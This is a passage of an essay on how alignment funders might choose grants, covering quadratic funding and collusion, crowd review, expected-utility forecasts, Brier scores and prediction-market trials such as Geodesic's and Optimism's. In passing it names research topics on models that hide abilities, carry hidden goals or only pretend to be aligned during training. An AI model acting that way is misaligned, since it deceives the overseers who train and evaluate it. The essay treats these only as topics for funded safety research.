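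The rule rewards projects that benefit many people a little, because each of them would otherwise leave the others to fund the project. In theory it produces the right amount of funding, but this assumes, among other things, that donors know what a project is worth to them and don't coordinate. An alignment project's benefits would go mostly to people who never hear of it. Donors would have to guess whether the research will work, and the square roots would produce a large grant if many of them wrongly guessed that it will.

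The formula is also easy to cheat. An applicant with £100 who opens ten accounts and gives £10 from each receives £1,000, and one who gives £1 from each of a hundred accounts receives £10,000. The original £100 comes back with the grant, so any match is profit. Organisers can demand proof of identity, which stops this trick if the checks are good.

Identity checks don't stop real people from colluding. Suppose ten applicants agree that each will give £10 to all ten of their projects. Each applicant spends £100, each project receives £1,000, and the sponsor pays £9,000 in total. A later version of the rule reduces the payment for any pair of donors who keep supporting the same projects. That would reduce the payment to the ten applicants' projects, since all 45 pairs of applicants support every project. It would also penalise honest donors who share a school of thought, and alignment has many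 such schools.

### How early votes sway later ones

Even honest voters are influenced by earlier votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave about 100,000 new comments one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote. A positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct the negative votes, so the lasting effect was mostly to inflate ratings.

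In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They split some of these people into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular in these groups than among people who saw no counts, and the most popular songs differed between groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Those middle songs resemble proposals near the funding line, where panels are also weakest.

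Copying matters because a crowd's strength is that independent errors cancel out. If the errors of *n* voters correlate at *ρ*, the crowd is worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent voters. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Organisers can keep the correlation down by hiding the totals until a person has voted and by showing proposals in random order. Neither will help if the voters have all read the same blog posts.

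### The grantmaking.ai round

In the summer of 2026, AI safety funders tried combining expert review with public comment. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Most applications were public, and anyone could comment on them. Three reviewers were to assess the applications: Gavin Leech, co-founder of Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader and donor. Applications received by 13 July had priority, and the organisers aimed to make all decisions by 28 July.

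The organisers set aside $100,000 of the $1 million for the best commenters to grant to others. That left $900,000, enough for 18 of the largest grants or 180 of the smallest. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes the round as a test, with about $1 million a month to follow if it went well.

The payment for comments is the most original part of the design. Comments cost the funder little, and a good one can save a reviewer hours. Commenting also trains new grantmakers in public. But the announcement doesn't define a top commenter. People will write what readers enjoy if votes decide, and may write what the three reviewers already think if those reviewers decide. It would be better to pay for comments that changed a reviewer's mind for a good reason, which would require reviewers to record a score before they read the discussion.

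One reader of the announcement suggested nearly this, because he worried that reviewers would anchor on the first comments or on familiar names. He proposed collecting their initial views in private and comparing them with their views after the discussion. The team answered that it had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. That was a missed opportunity, because the comparison would have required no extra reading.

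The builders worried about gaming, popularity contests, poor reviews that help harmful projects get money, and the damage that public criticism can do to people. At the time of that post, they hadn't decided how to treat negative comments. If critics are too polite to object in public, a proposal with five endorsements and no objections could be either excellent or flawed. Comments that only funders can read would help, but applicants couldn't answer them.

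The organisers wrote both posts before making any grants, so neither shows which projects won or whether the comments improved the choices. Grantees promised short public updates every quarter, which should eventually let readers compare projects that the commenters liked with projects that only the reviewers liked.

### When a crowd knows something a panel does not

*Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2016) compares how the crowd on the fundraising site Kickstarter and a panel of national experts judged proposals for theatre projects. The two groups agreed more than one might expect, and when they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in results between those projects and the ones both groups supported. This is decent evidence that experts reject some good projects. It can't show how many good projects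 the crowd refused, because the comparison of results covers only projects the crowd funded.

Theatre audiences also know whether they would buy a ticket, which experts have to guess. Similarly, engineers who monitor AI agents know whether they would use a proposed monitoring tool, and researchers know whether they need a proposed dataset. Someone in a crowd may have tried the same experiment and never published the failure. Former colleagues know whether an applicant finishes projects. A panel of three is unlikely to have any of this information, but a funder can ask a crowd directly whether they would use the proposed work, have tried it, or have worked with the applicant.

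A crowd is much less useful for judging whether a proof is sound or whether a method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones. If only one reader in a thousand can see the error in a theoretical proposal, that reader's vote counts for little against the other 999. But the reader can still explain the error in a written comment, which the panel can check.

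## Structured forecasts of project outcomes

If a reviewer gives a proposal a 30% chance of producing a tool that two AI companies use by the end of 2028, the funder can later check that forecast. The funder can't check a score of 7 out of 10, because it doesn't refer to any particular event. Forecasting also requires reviewers to estimate a project's chance of success separately from its value, which they often fail to do. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, reviewers tended to assume that a method would work and then judged how exciting that would be.

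### From a proposal to an expected value

The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan proposed judging research by its *expected utility*, the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, turned this into a procedure for funders:

1. The funder, with advice from the applicants, turns the plan into one or more outcomes. Each has a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it has happened.
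2. Reviewers estimate the probability of each outcome if the funder pays for the project, and the probability if it doesn't.
3. They score how valuable each outcome would be to science and to society.
4. The funder combines the probabilities and values into one figure per proposal.
5. After the deadline, the funder checks which outcomes happened and asks experts to score the results. Reviewers can then see how accurate they were.

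Impact scores run from 1 to 10, and each extra point doubles the value, so a score of 5 is worth 2⁵, or 32, and a score of 9 is worth 512. Wu and Dworkin chose this scale because a few research projects have far more impact than the rest. The funder should convert the scores to values before averaging them. If two reviewers give scores of 4 and 10, their average score of 7 is worth 128, but the average of the two values is 520. An enthusiastic reviewer therefore has much more influence than they would on an ordinary panel, which helps unusual projects but also rewards exaggeration.

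Suppose an alignment fund is comparing two projects with the same budget. One would extend a set of tests for abilities that models hide. Reviewers give it an 80% chance of success and an impact score of 5. The other would look for a way to prove that a large model has no hidden goals of a certain kind. Reviewers give it a 10% chance of success and an impact score of 9.

safe project: 0.8 × 32 = 25.6

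unlikely project: 0.1 × 512 = 51.2

The unlikely project is worth twice as much as the safe one, but its lead disappears if its true chance of success is 5% or its true score is 8. If the fund had treated the scores as ordinary points, the safe project would have won by 4.0 to 0.9. A doubling scale therefore favours long shots, and the fund should be sure that it wants to favour them.

Many projects have an earlier result worth counting. Suppose the proof has a 40% chance of working on a small model, with an impact score of 5. Success on a large model would include that result, so the second milestone adds only its extra value:

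expected utility = *u*₁ × *P*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₁) × *P*₂ = 32 × 0.4 + (512 − 32) × 0.1 = 60.8

Here *u* is the value of a milestone and *P* its probability. If the two outcomes are separate (neither includes the other), the funder adds *u*₁ × *P*₁ and *u*₂ × *P*₂. Funders who copy the published formulas need to correct two errors. For separate outcomes, Wu and Dworkin subtract a further term for the case in which both happen, but this is an algebra mistake, since their own starting equation reduces to the simple sum. The web version of their formula for successive milestones also has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign.

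### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the safe project succeeds and the unlikely one fails, the forecasts of 80% and 10% score 0.04 and 0.01. Forecasters get the best score, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes a project has a 10% chance of success expects a score of 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.13 for saying 30%.

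The score combines two skills. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster who gives every coin flip a 50% chance of heads has perfect calibration but no resolution.

Brier scores barely distinguish between low probabilities such as 5% and 10%, even though that difference was enough to decide between the two projects above. If 10% of projects of some kind succeed, a forecaster who always says 5% has an expected score of 0.0925, barely worse than the 0.09 for saying 10%. A funder would need results from nearly 600 projects for that gap to be twice its standard error.

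### The Federation of American Scientists pilot

In autumn 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, tried the procedure with Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Wu reports in *Predicting Progress* that the two organizations recruited 20 experts to review five life science proposals, and 19 finished. Each expert read one proposal, assumed it would receive $50 million over five years, and made three forecasts for each of two milestones: the probability of success, the scientific impact and the social impact. For each impact score, they gave a best guess and a range.

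The last column below applies the formulas above to the reviewers' average forecasts, counting scientific and social value equally.

| Proposal | Second milestone | Chance of first | Chance of second | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Builds on first | 80% | 41% | 200 |
| 2 | Builds on first | 88% | 36% | 114 |
| 3 | Builds on first | 68% | 34% | 118 |
| 4 | Unclear | 72% | 47% | 49 or 76 |
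| 5 | Separate | 55% | 40% | 61 |

Proposal 4 shows that the wording of a milestone can change a proposal's rank. Its first milestone was a tool for stimulating and recording the neurons of a roundworm, and its second was a model that predicts how those neurons respond. The organisers meant the second to include the first, but one reviewer seems to have judged the model alone and thought it would not greatly improve our understanding of the brain. Proposal 4 ranks below proposal 5 if the second milestone includes the first, and above it if the two are separate. Wu recommends starting the second milestone with the words "Complete milestone 1 and", and telling reviewers how the funder will combine their answers.

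Two thirds of reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing, leaving aside complaints about the proposals themselves. Several liked judging feasibility and impact separately. Others felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals were two to four pages long and contained little detail about methods. Reviewers also liked that they didn't have to rate the lead researcher's reputation, though a few reasonably wanted to know who would do the work, since a team's skill affects its chance of success.

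The impact scores remain subjective. In a separate survey, academics rated the scientific impact of an average NIH grant at 5.2, give or take 1.5. Each point on the scale represents a doubling of impact, so 1.5 points is a factor of 2.8. No reviewer in the pilot scored more than one proposal, so a difference between two proposals' scores could also come from one group of reviewers being more generous.

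The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether using forecasts leads to better choices of projects than using ordinary scores. It does show that experts can fill in the forms without help. The forecasts' accuracy may never be fully checked, because they are conditional on each project being funded by 2025. The pilot had no money to give, and forecasts about a project that never started can't be checked.

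### Choosing an outcome for alignment work

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. Milestones have the same problem. One milestone in the pilot was to screen a library of genes and "publish promising new interactions", which a team could achieve by publishing almost anything. Loopholes like this make success more likely but less valuable, and reviewers can't tell whether to forecast the milestone as written or as intended.

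An alignment applicant might promise to "develop a method for detecting hidden goals in language models". A better milestone would be: "By 31 December 2028, a team with no ties to the applicants reports that the method found the hidden goal in at least eight of ten models with planted goals, and raised a false alarm on at most one of ten models without them." This leaves the applicants free to change their technique. They shouldn't have the final say on the wording, because they could get a better forecast by choosing an easier milestone.

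Forecasts should also include milestones for negative results. Wu and Dworkin left these out of their pilot to save reviewers' time, but an alignment funder can ask for the probability that a project answers its question, whether the result is positive or negative.

Finding one question that suits many different projects is harder. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* tried this in August 2026 with 18 AI safety proposals, ranging from theoretical research to journalism and political campaigns. The company, which sells this forecasting service, asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a publicly recorded step that required significant resources and relied on the project's new work. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, a yes required two leading AI companies or government safety institutes to document their use of its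 tools in official evaluations. FutureSearch left out projects that the question didn't suit, such as community spaces.

Uptake is a reasonable proxy for value, but it can mislead. The required level of uptake varies, so the forecasts depend on the choice of target as much as on the organisations. PauseAI US, a campaign group, had a forecast 7% chance, without a grant, of getting ten members of Congress to sign its letter, while the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had a 78% chance of getting two citations in government proceedings. The deadline also favours quick work over theory meant for much more capable systems. Like citations, uptake may have nothing to do with safety.

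A funder can test a proxy outcome by asking how much the project would be worth without it. Suppose a theory project is worth 100 with uptake by 2028 and 90 without it. Raising the chance of uptake by 20 percentage points then adds only 2 to the project's expected value, so the forecast barely helps the funder decide whether to fund it. For such projects, replication or a blind rating of the finished work would be a better outcome to forecast.

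### What the grant changes

A project that would succeed anyway doesn't need the money, so Wu and Dworkin suggest subtracting the expected utility without the grant from the expected utility with it. Suppose the safe project above had a 70% chance of succeeding without the grant, because a company would probably build the tests itself, and the unlikely one had a 2% chance. The grant would add 3.2 (0.1 × 32) to the safe project's expected utility and about 41 (0.08 × 512) to the unlikely one's. By this measure, the unlikely project is worth about 13 times as much to the fund as the safe one, up from twice as much.

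FutureSearch forecast each outcome at three levels of funding: nothing, part of the remaining request, and all of it. The forecasts with no grant allow for other donors stepping in. These are six of the 18 proposals, with the gain per million dollars added:

| Proposal | Request | Chance with no grant | Chance with full grant | Gain (points) | Gain per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
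| Tarbell Center (AI journalism) | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 18 |
| Timaeus (technical research) | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 5 |
| ControlAI (political campaign) | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 31 |
| Abram Demski (theory) | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 76 |
| Transluce (oversight tools) | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 5 |
| AI Safety Camp (training) | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 200 |

Tarbell has the highest probability in the exercise but ties for the smallest gain. ControlAI gains most in total, and AI Safety Camp gains most per dollar. To choose the best grant, the donor still has to put a value on each outcome, because the camp's target of having safety groups adopt two of its outputs may matter less than 250 parliamentarians signing ControlAI's statements.

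Forecasts for partial grants help a donor decide how much to give. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance by 15 percentage points, and the next $750,000 by only 16. If the forecasts are right, a donor could do more by part-funding several projects than by filling one budget.

The whole exercise cost $57, or about $3.17 per proposal. At that price, forecasts for 800 proposals would cost about $2,500. However, the forecasts came from automated web research, averaging 78 searches per proposal, and FutureSearch didn't contact the applicants. A new researcher's 1,200-word application would give FutureSearch much less to search for. FutureSearch also warns that a red flag gets too little attention if it barely affects the chance of uptake.

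Forecasters can easily get these forecasts wrong without noticing. A forecaster who is asked how likely a project is to succeed "if fully funded" may imagine a world in which many donors liked it, perhaps because the team was good. That probability is higher than the one the donor needs, which is the chance of success if this donor fills the funding gap and nothing else about the project is different. Prediction markets on funded projects have the same problem. In a separate article, FutureSearch argues that a forecast can support a decision only if a specific person supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. Grants usually meet these conditions.

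The estimated gains are uncertain. FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to a Claude Code agent with the same instructions, and the agent's estimates of success without a grant were 4, 16 and 17 points higher than FutureSearch's own. The median gain from full funding across the 18 proposals was only 13 points. Some errors will cancel when a forecaster subtracts the estimate without a grant from the estimate with full funding, but nobody knows how many.

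None of the forecasts can be checked yet, and even in 2029 the results will be weak evidence about the gains from funding. The forecasts imply that about six of the 18 projects will reach their outcomes with no money from the donor, and eight or nine if the donor funds them all. Chance could easily change either total by two. No one will be able to observe how each project would have done with different funding, either. If an average grant raises the chance of uptake from 33% to 47%, as these forecasts imply, a funder would need to give grants to about 180 projects chosen at random and withhold them from another 180 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

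### How accurate funders and experts have been

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has published one of the fullest records of a funder's own forecasts. Its staff could add predictions to the write-up for each grant, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 of these predictions. Staff had marked 743 of them true or false, and those 743 had a Brier score of 0.217.

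Calibration was good except for predictions above 90%, where events happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight predictions in that group. Resolution was low, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38 between forecasts and events. This correlation isn't comparable to the validity of 0.3 used in earlier examples, because staff could do well by knowing that some questions were easier than others. A funder choosing between proposals needs forecasters who can tell which projects will do better on the same question.

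Prieto notes that most forecasts took seconds or minutes, so more effort might improve them. Forecasters usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the record look better than it was. Missing scores may have had the same effect. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and staff could not reach a verdict on 115 more, about one in seven of those they had assessed.

GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, found a different pattern in the 198 of its 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023 that had results (*Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 2024). Its researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones. Events they gave a 10–20% chance, averaging 17%, happened 25% of the time. GiveWell and its grantees were also often too optimistic about timelines. One forecast concerned a cost-effectiveness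 estimate due by April 2023, but researchers had too little new data to update the estimate by then.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects, but their average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Academics were more accurate than other people, but experts in the relevant field were no better than other academics. More confident forecasters were less accurate, whereas reviewers' confidence at NeurIPS 2014 predicted citations. A funder should therefore test whether confidence is informative before giving it any weight.

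These findings suggest averaging several forecasts, then moving the average towards what past projects achieved. But an alignment funder has few past projects to use, and the size of an experiment's treatment effect may be easier to predict than whether a new research method will work. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert forecasts about AI, also says that experts and proven forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. An alignment team might therefore miss its deadlines while the models it studies improve faster than expected.

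### Whether forecasts change decisions

Even accurate forecasts are of little use if nobody acts on them. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the three grantmaking.ai reviewers and once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued in April 2026 that forecasts had usually gone unused. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, mostly on platforms, tools and tournaments. He credits other grants with getting hens out of cages and families out of poverty, but saw hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

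Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March, though it still pays for forecasting through other programmes. One reader of Abramovitch's post put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that its work had influenced AI companies and governments, but that most of the details were confidential. His one public example was a prediction by forecasters that AI systems would soon get top scores on most existing benchmarks, which partly inspired a Coefficient call for proposals to build better ones. The prediction did influence a grantmaking decision, but that decision was about which topic to fund, not which proposal. As Abramovitch pointed out, the chief executive also has an obvious interest in the argument.

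An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting, doubted that any important institution could use the difference between 63% and 65%, but thought that writing good questions exposes disagreements and makes people explain their reasoning. Wu found some support for this in the pilot, where reviewers' written explanations showed that they had read the same milestone differently. A panel could get much of that benefit by defining success carefully, without asking for any probabilities.

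*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by the executive director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, argues that forecasters spend weeks on exact wording but too little time finding out what decision-makers need to know. This seems less of a problem for grants, because the funder already has a decision to make and can write the questions itself. But the published records don't show that funders have used forecasts to make grant decisions. Wu and Dworkin reported that Open Philanthropy's forecasts did not directly influence its funding decisions, and neither Prieto nor GiveWell describes a grant that a forecast changed. Vivalt, who also replied to Abramovitch, is planning a randomised trial of whether forecasts affect decisions.

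An alignment funder can run a test that needs fewer resources, which Wu suggests to government agencies. Reviewers of full proposals add forecasts to their usual scores, and the panel makes its decisions without using them. If four reviewers each spent ten extra minutes per proposal, forecasts for 101 proposals would take about 67 hours in total. The funder then lists the projects it would have chosen from the forecasts and compares them with the panel's choices. If the two lists differ, the funder can reread the proposals that appear on only one and set aside a few grants for projects on the forecast-based list that the panel rejected. If the lists are almost the same, the forecasts add little to selection, though they may still help the funder notice when a project is failing.

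## Idea markets and conditional prediction markets

Reviewers usually lose nothing when they give careless forecasts, but in a prediction market, careless forecasters lose money to better-informed ones. People who know nothing about a proposal don't have to bet on it. Prices depend most on the people willing to risk the most money, so the funder doesn't have to decide in advance whose opinion to trust.

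Funders can use markets in at least three ways. In an *idea market*, people trade shares in competing proposals, and each share later pays according to an expert verdict on the proposal. In a *conditional market*, people bet on what a project will achieve if the funder chooses it, and the organiser cancels the trades on projects the funder doesn't choose. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that governments should evaluate policies with markets, a system he called futarchy. Under *retroactive funding*, investors pay for projects at the start and a funder later buys the successful ones from them, so the investors select projects at their own risk.

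### How a market works with few traders

An ordinary market needs a buyer for every seller, but a market in one alignment proposal might attract only a handful of people. The usual solution is a program that is always ready to trade, at a price set by Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule*. For a share that pays $1 if the answer to a question is yes:

price = exp(*s*/*b*) ÷ (1 + exp(*s*/*b*))

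Here exp is the exponential function, *s* is the number of yes shares sold so far minus the number of no shares, and *b* is an amount the sponsor chooses. Before anyone trades, *s* is 0 and the price is 50 cents. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move. Someone who moves the price from *p* to *q* and holds the shares until the end makes

profit if yes = *b* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

profit if no = *b* × ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

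Suppose *b* is $100 and the question is whether a project will release a working monitoring tool by the end of 2028. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% buys 40.5 shares for $22.31, which raises the price from 50 to 60 cents. If the tool appears, she makes about $18. If it doesn't, she loses the $22.31. By her estimate, she gains about $2 on average. If she kept buying until the price reached 70 cents, she would expect a small loss overall, so she maximizes her expected profit by stopping when the price matches her estimate.

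The sponsor pays for the traders' combined profit. When several people trade one after another, the logarithms add up, so their combined profit depends only on the opening and closing prices. If the market opened at even odds and the answer is yes, the sponsor loses *b* × ln(closing price ÷ 0.5). The closing price can't exceed 1, so the loss can't exceed *b* × ln(1 ÷ 0.5), or *b* ln 2. If *b* is $100, the limit is $69.31, however many people trade. The same limit applies if the answer is no.

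This makes markets look cheap, but it also limits what traders can earn by reading proposals. They can win money from one another, but only if some of them are willing to lose it. Pier and colleagues paid their NIH reviewers about $83 per review, which is more than all the traders together could get from this sponsor on one proposal. A conditional market also pays out only if the funder chooses the project, so with 60 grants for 800 proposals, the sponsor would expect to pay at most about $5 per proposal. Raising that to $83 would require a *b* of about $1,600, compared with about $200 on a shortlist of 101 proposals with 60 grants. A market therefore makes more sense for a shortlist than for the first cut, when most proposals have little chance of being funded and traders have little reason to read them.

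A small *b* also makes prices cheap to manipulate. With *b* at $100, an applicant can push the price of their own project from 50 to 80 cents by spending about $92. If the true chance of success is 50%, the applicant loses $22 on average, which is little to spend for a better chance at a $50,000 grant. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, but only if they notice the change. A funder should worry if prices rise just before the deadline on very few trades, or if most prices never move from where they opened.

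### Markets on research results

Most of the evidence on markets in science comes from replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment. Across four large projects, market prices correctly predicted whether the result would replicate for 76 of 104 studies (73%). Surveys that asked people for a probability were correct for 68 of 103 (66%). With about a hundred studies, the seven-point gap could be due to chance.

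A grant decision is more like predicting the result of a new experiment. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research*, set up markets on 22 hypotheses about what makes groups innovate, before another team tested them in an online game. The 39 participants, mostly academic researchers, answered a survey and then traded for two weeks with $50 each. A share paid out if the result went in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times more likely under the hypothesis than under the alternative. Only six of the 22 hypotheses met both conditions.

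| | Market | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average forecast probability | 58% | 54% |
| Rank correlation with the results | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Successes among the six hypotheses rated highest | 2 | 2 |

Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, though with 22 hypotheses the market's true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65. A funder that backed the six highest-priced hypotheses would have had two successes, the same as with the survey's top six, compared with an average of 1.6 for six picked at random. Both methods were also far too optimistic. Someone who bet against every hypothesis would have been right 16 times, while the market's prices were on the right side of 50% only 11 times.

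Viganola and colleagues got better results from the market when they averaged its prices over the second half of the trading period instead of using the last price. The correlation rose to 0.48, and the averaged prices were significantly more accurate than the survey. A funder that runs a market should probably average prices too, because one late trade can move the final price a long way.

Replications may be easier to predict than new experiments because traders can see how strong the original result was. Alignment proposals, like new experiments, have no original result to go on, so the 73% figure for replications is a poor guide to how well a market would sort them.

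Surveys are also much cheaper than markets. The traders' starting money came to $1,950, or about $89 per hypothesis, while the prizes for accurate survey answers totaled at most $200. Both totals also cover a second set of forecasts, about the size of each effect. A funder might as well ask everyone for a probability and take the average, unless it expects a few people to know far more than the rest.

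A survey can't easily reward someone for finding out more. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which some traders had private information. When that information later became public, prices were as accurate as when everyone had started with the same facts, and the informed traders still made a profit. In principle, researchers could fund their work by trading on what they discover and then publishing it. But real findings take much longer to arrive, and a researcher with no savings would have no money to trade with.

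### Geodesic's trial

In autumn 2025, Geodesic, a new AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, let traders choose three research projects for MARS, a programme in which students work with alignment mentors. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) sets out nine proposals in three groups: three for Cameron Tice, two for Puria Radmard and Shi Feng together, and four for Lennie Wells. Anyone could trade for about two weeks on Manifold, which uses play money.

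Each proposal had five yes-or-no questions, all conditional on the project being chosen. Geodesic averaged the five prices and took the proposal with the highest average in each group. With a start date of 1 December 2025, the last possible dates for the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Last possible date |
| --- | --- |
| A post on the forum LessWrong within six months, with at least 50 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 |
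| If there is such a post, at least 150 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 |
| A paper on the preprint site arXiv within nine months | 1 September 2026 |
| If there is a paper, acceptance at one of three top machine learning conferences within six months | 1 March 2027 |
| If there is a paper, at least 10 citations within a year | 1 September 2027 |

The organiser, JasonB, later announced the three winners. Tice's group would study "goal crystallisation", meaning whether a model that only pretends to be aligned during training keeps its original goals. Radmard and Feng's group would test whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities. Wells's group would build models that learn which tasks humans can oversee well and resist applying what they learn on those tasks to other tasks. The markets on the other six proposals were cancelled.

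Three of the five deadlines have passed, but Geodesic does not appear to have published how the markets resolved. The third project produced at least one forum post, *Whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated*, which reported promising early results. The post began as an internal memo explaining the research proposal to the students, and most of it is about ideas rather than experiments, so it could have received its upvotes even if every experiment had failed. The flaw is in the choice of outcome, since traders were right to bet on whatever determined the payout.

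Averaging the five prices caused another problem, which a Manifold user pointed out with an example. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and that paper would have a 50% chance of conference acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to be accepted and to get ten citations.

| | Project A | Project B |
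| --- | --- | --- |
| Price: paper | 80% | 20% |
| Price: acceptance, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Price: citations, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Average of the three prices | 60% | 73% |
| Actual chance of an accepted paper | 40% | 20% |

Project B has the higher average although it is half as likely to produce an accepted paper. Multiplying each conditional price by the chance of a paper fixes this. Geodesic agreed that this would make more sense but kept the simple average so that traders could easily see which project was ahead. It thought such cases were unlikely because even a small team can usually produce a paper in nine months. That is a fair argument for short student projects, but a fund that backs projects with a low chance of success would often face such cases.

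Funders would learn little about whether the markets chose well, even from a full set of results. There will be at most 15 outcomes, from only three projects, and nobody will find out how the six cancelled proposals would have done. Geodesic could have learned more by having the mentors rank their own proposals in private before trading began. If the mentors and traders had picked the same three, Geodesic would have known within two weeks that the market added nothing to the choice.

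The organisation, now called Geodesic Research, has since settled on the single problem of preparing models to stay aligned through later training. It expects that mission to guide all its projects, so it may have less use for a market.

### When a conditional price misleads

A conditional price, like a forecast of how a project will do "if fully funded", can reflect the reason for choosing the project as well as what the money would achieve.

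Suppose a fund will back an ambitious project only if a strong engineer joins the team, which has a 50% chance of happening. The project has a 60% chance of success with the engineer and a 10% chance without her. Traders' bets count only if the fund backs the project, which would mean the engineer had joined, so they price it at 60%. But if the fund committed today, before the engineer decides, the chance of success would be 35%. A rival project with a steady 45% chance of success would be the better choice, even though its price is lower.

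It helps if the funder promises to follow the prices, because its private reasons then no longer affect which projects get funded. This only partly solves the problem, because news can arrive while the market is open. When a project's prospects depend on upcoming news, a trader can bid up its price at little risk, because bad news would lower the price, leave the project unfunded and cancel the trade. If the news doesn't come before trading closes, the price may still be too high.

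The remedy is to choose at random some of the time. Suppose the fund decides one case in ten by tossing a coin between the two projects, and the rest as before. If bets count whenever the fund chooses the project, the price falls only from 60% to 57.5%, because the engineer has still joined in most of those cases. If bets count only when the coin decided, the price falls to 35%, which is the number the fund wants. Far fewer bets then count, so the sponsor has to make the stakes ten times as large to keep traders interested. The fund must also accept that it will sometimes back the weaker project.

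A reader asked Geodesic whether it would randomise, as the blogger Dynomight recommends. Geodesic declined because the proposals were all similar kinds of project, the market itself would make the decision, and the mentors were trading too, so their knowledge would already be in the prices. These reasons seem reasonable for two weeks of trading on small student projects, when little news was likely to arrive. They would be weak for a large alignment fund whose panel has the final say, because the panel reads confidential references and interviews applicants, and traders would have to guess what it had learned. Such a fund could draw a few projects at random from its shortlist and let only those markets pay out.

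### Optimism's comparison with a grants council

In 2025, the blockchain project Optimism compared markets with a committee by having traders and its grants council each pick five projects from the same list of 22. Each winner would receive 100,000 Optimism tokens, with the aim of increasing the money that users had deposited in the projects on Optimism's family of networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports the results after 84 days.

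The two lists shared two projects, compared with 1.1 expected by chance. The published top tens shared seven, compared with 4.5 expected by chance. So the traders and the council agreed loosely, about as much as the expert panels and applicants did in earlier comparisons.

Deposits in the traders' picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Almost all of that lead came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. If one council member had scored it slightly higher, the two sides could have nearly tied. The traders picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst of all the picks. The council's picks were closer to average. The traders' pattern is more attractive to a funder who cares mainly about finding a few outstanding projects, but the two sides differed on only three picks each,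 which is too few to show that the pattern would happen again.

The forecasts were very poor. Traders predicted total growth of about $239 million for their five picks, and one participant in the discussion put the actual growth at about $31 million. Optimism suspects play money was partly to blame, since traders lost nothing by exaggerating, and that some people traded to win grants for particular projects. It also had to remove 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters.

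Play-money markets can forecast well. Hypermind (2026), a play-money site, found in its own analysis that prices in 1,141 of its markets were as accurate as those on the largest real-money platforms. Its rules differ from Optimism's in ways that could matter. Hypermind doesn't replace play money that traders lose, and its best traders share real prizes of a few thousand euros a year. Traders in a contest that lasts one season don't have time to build a record worth protecting.

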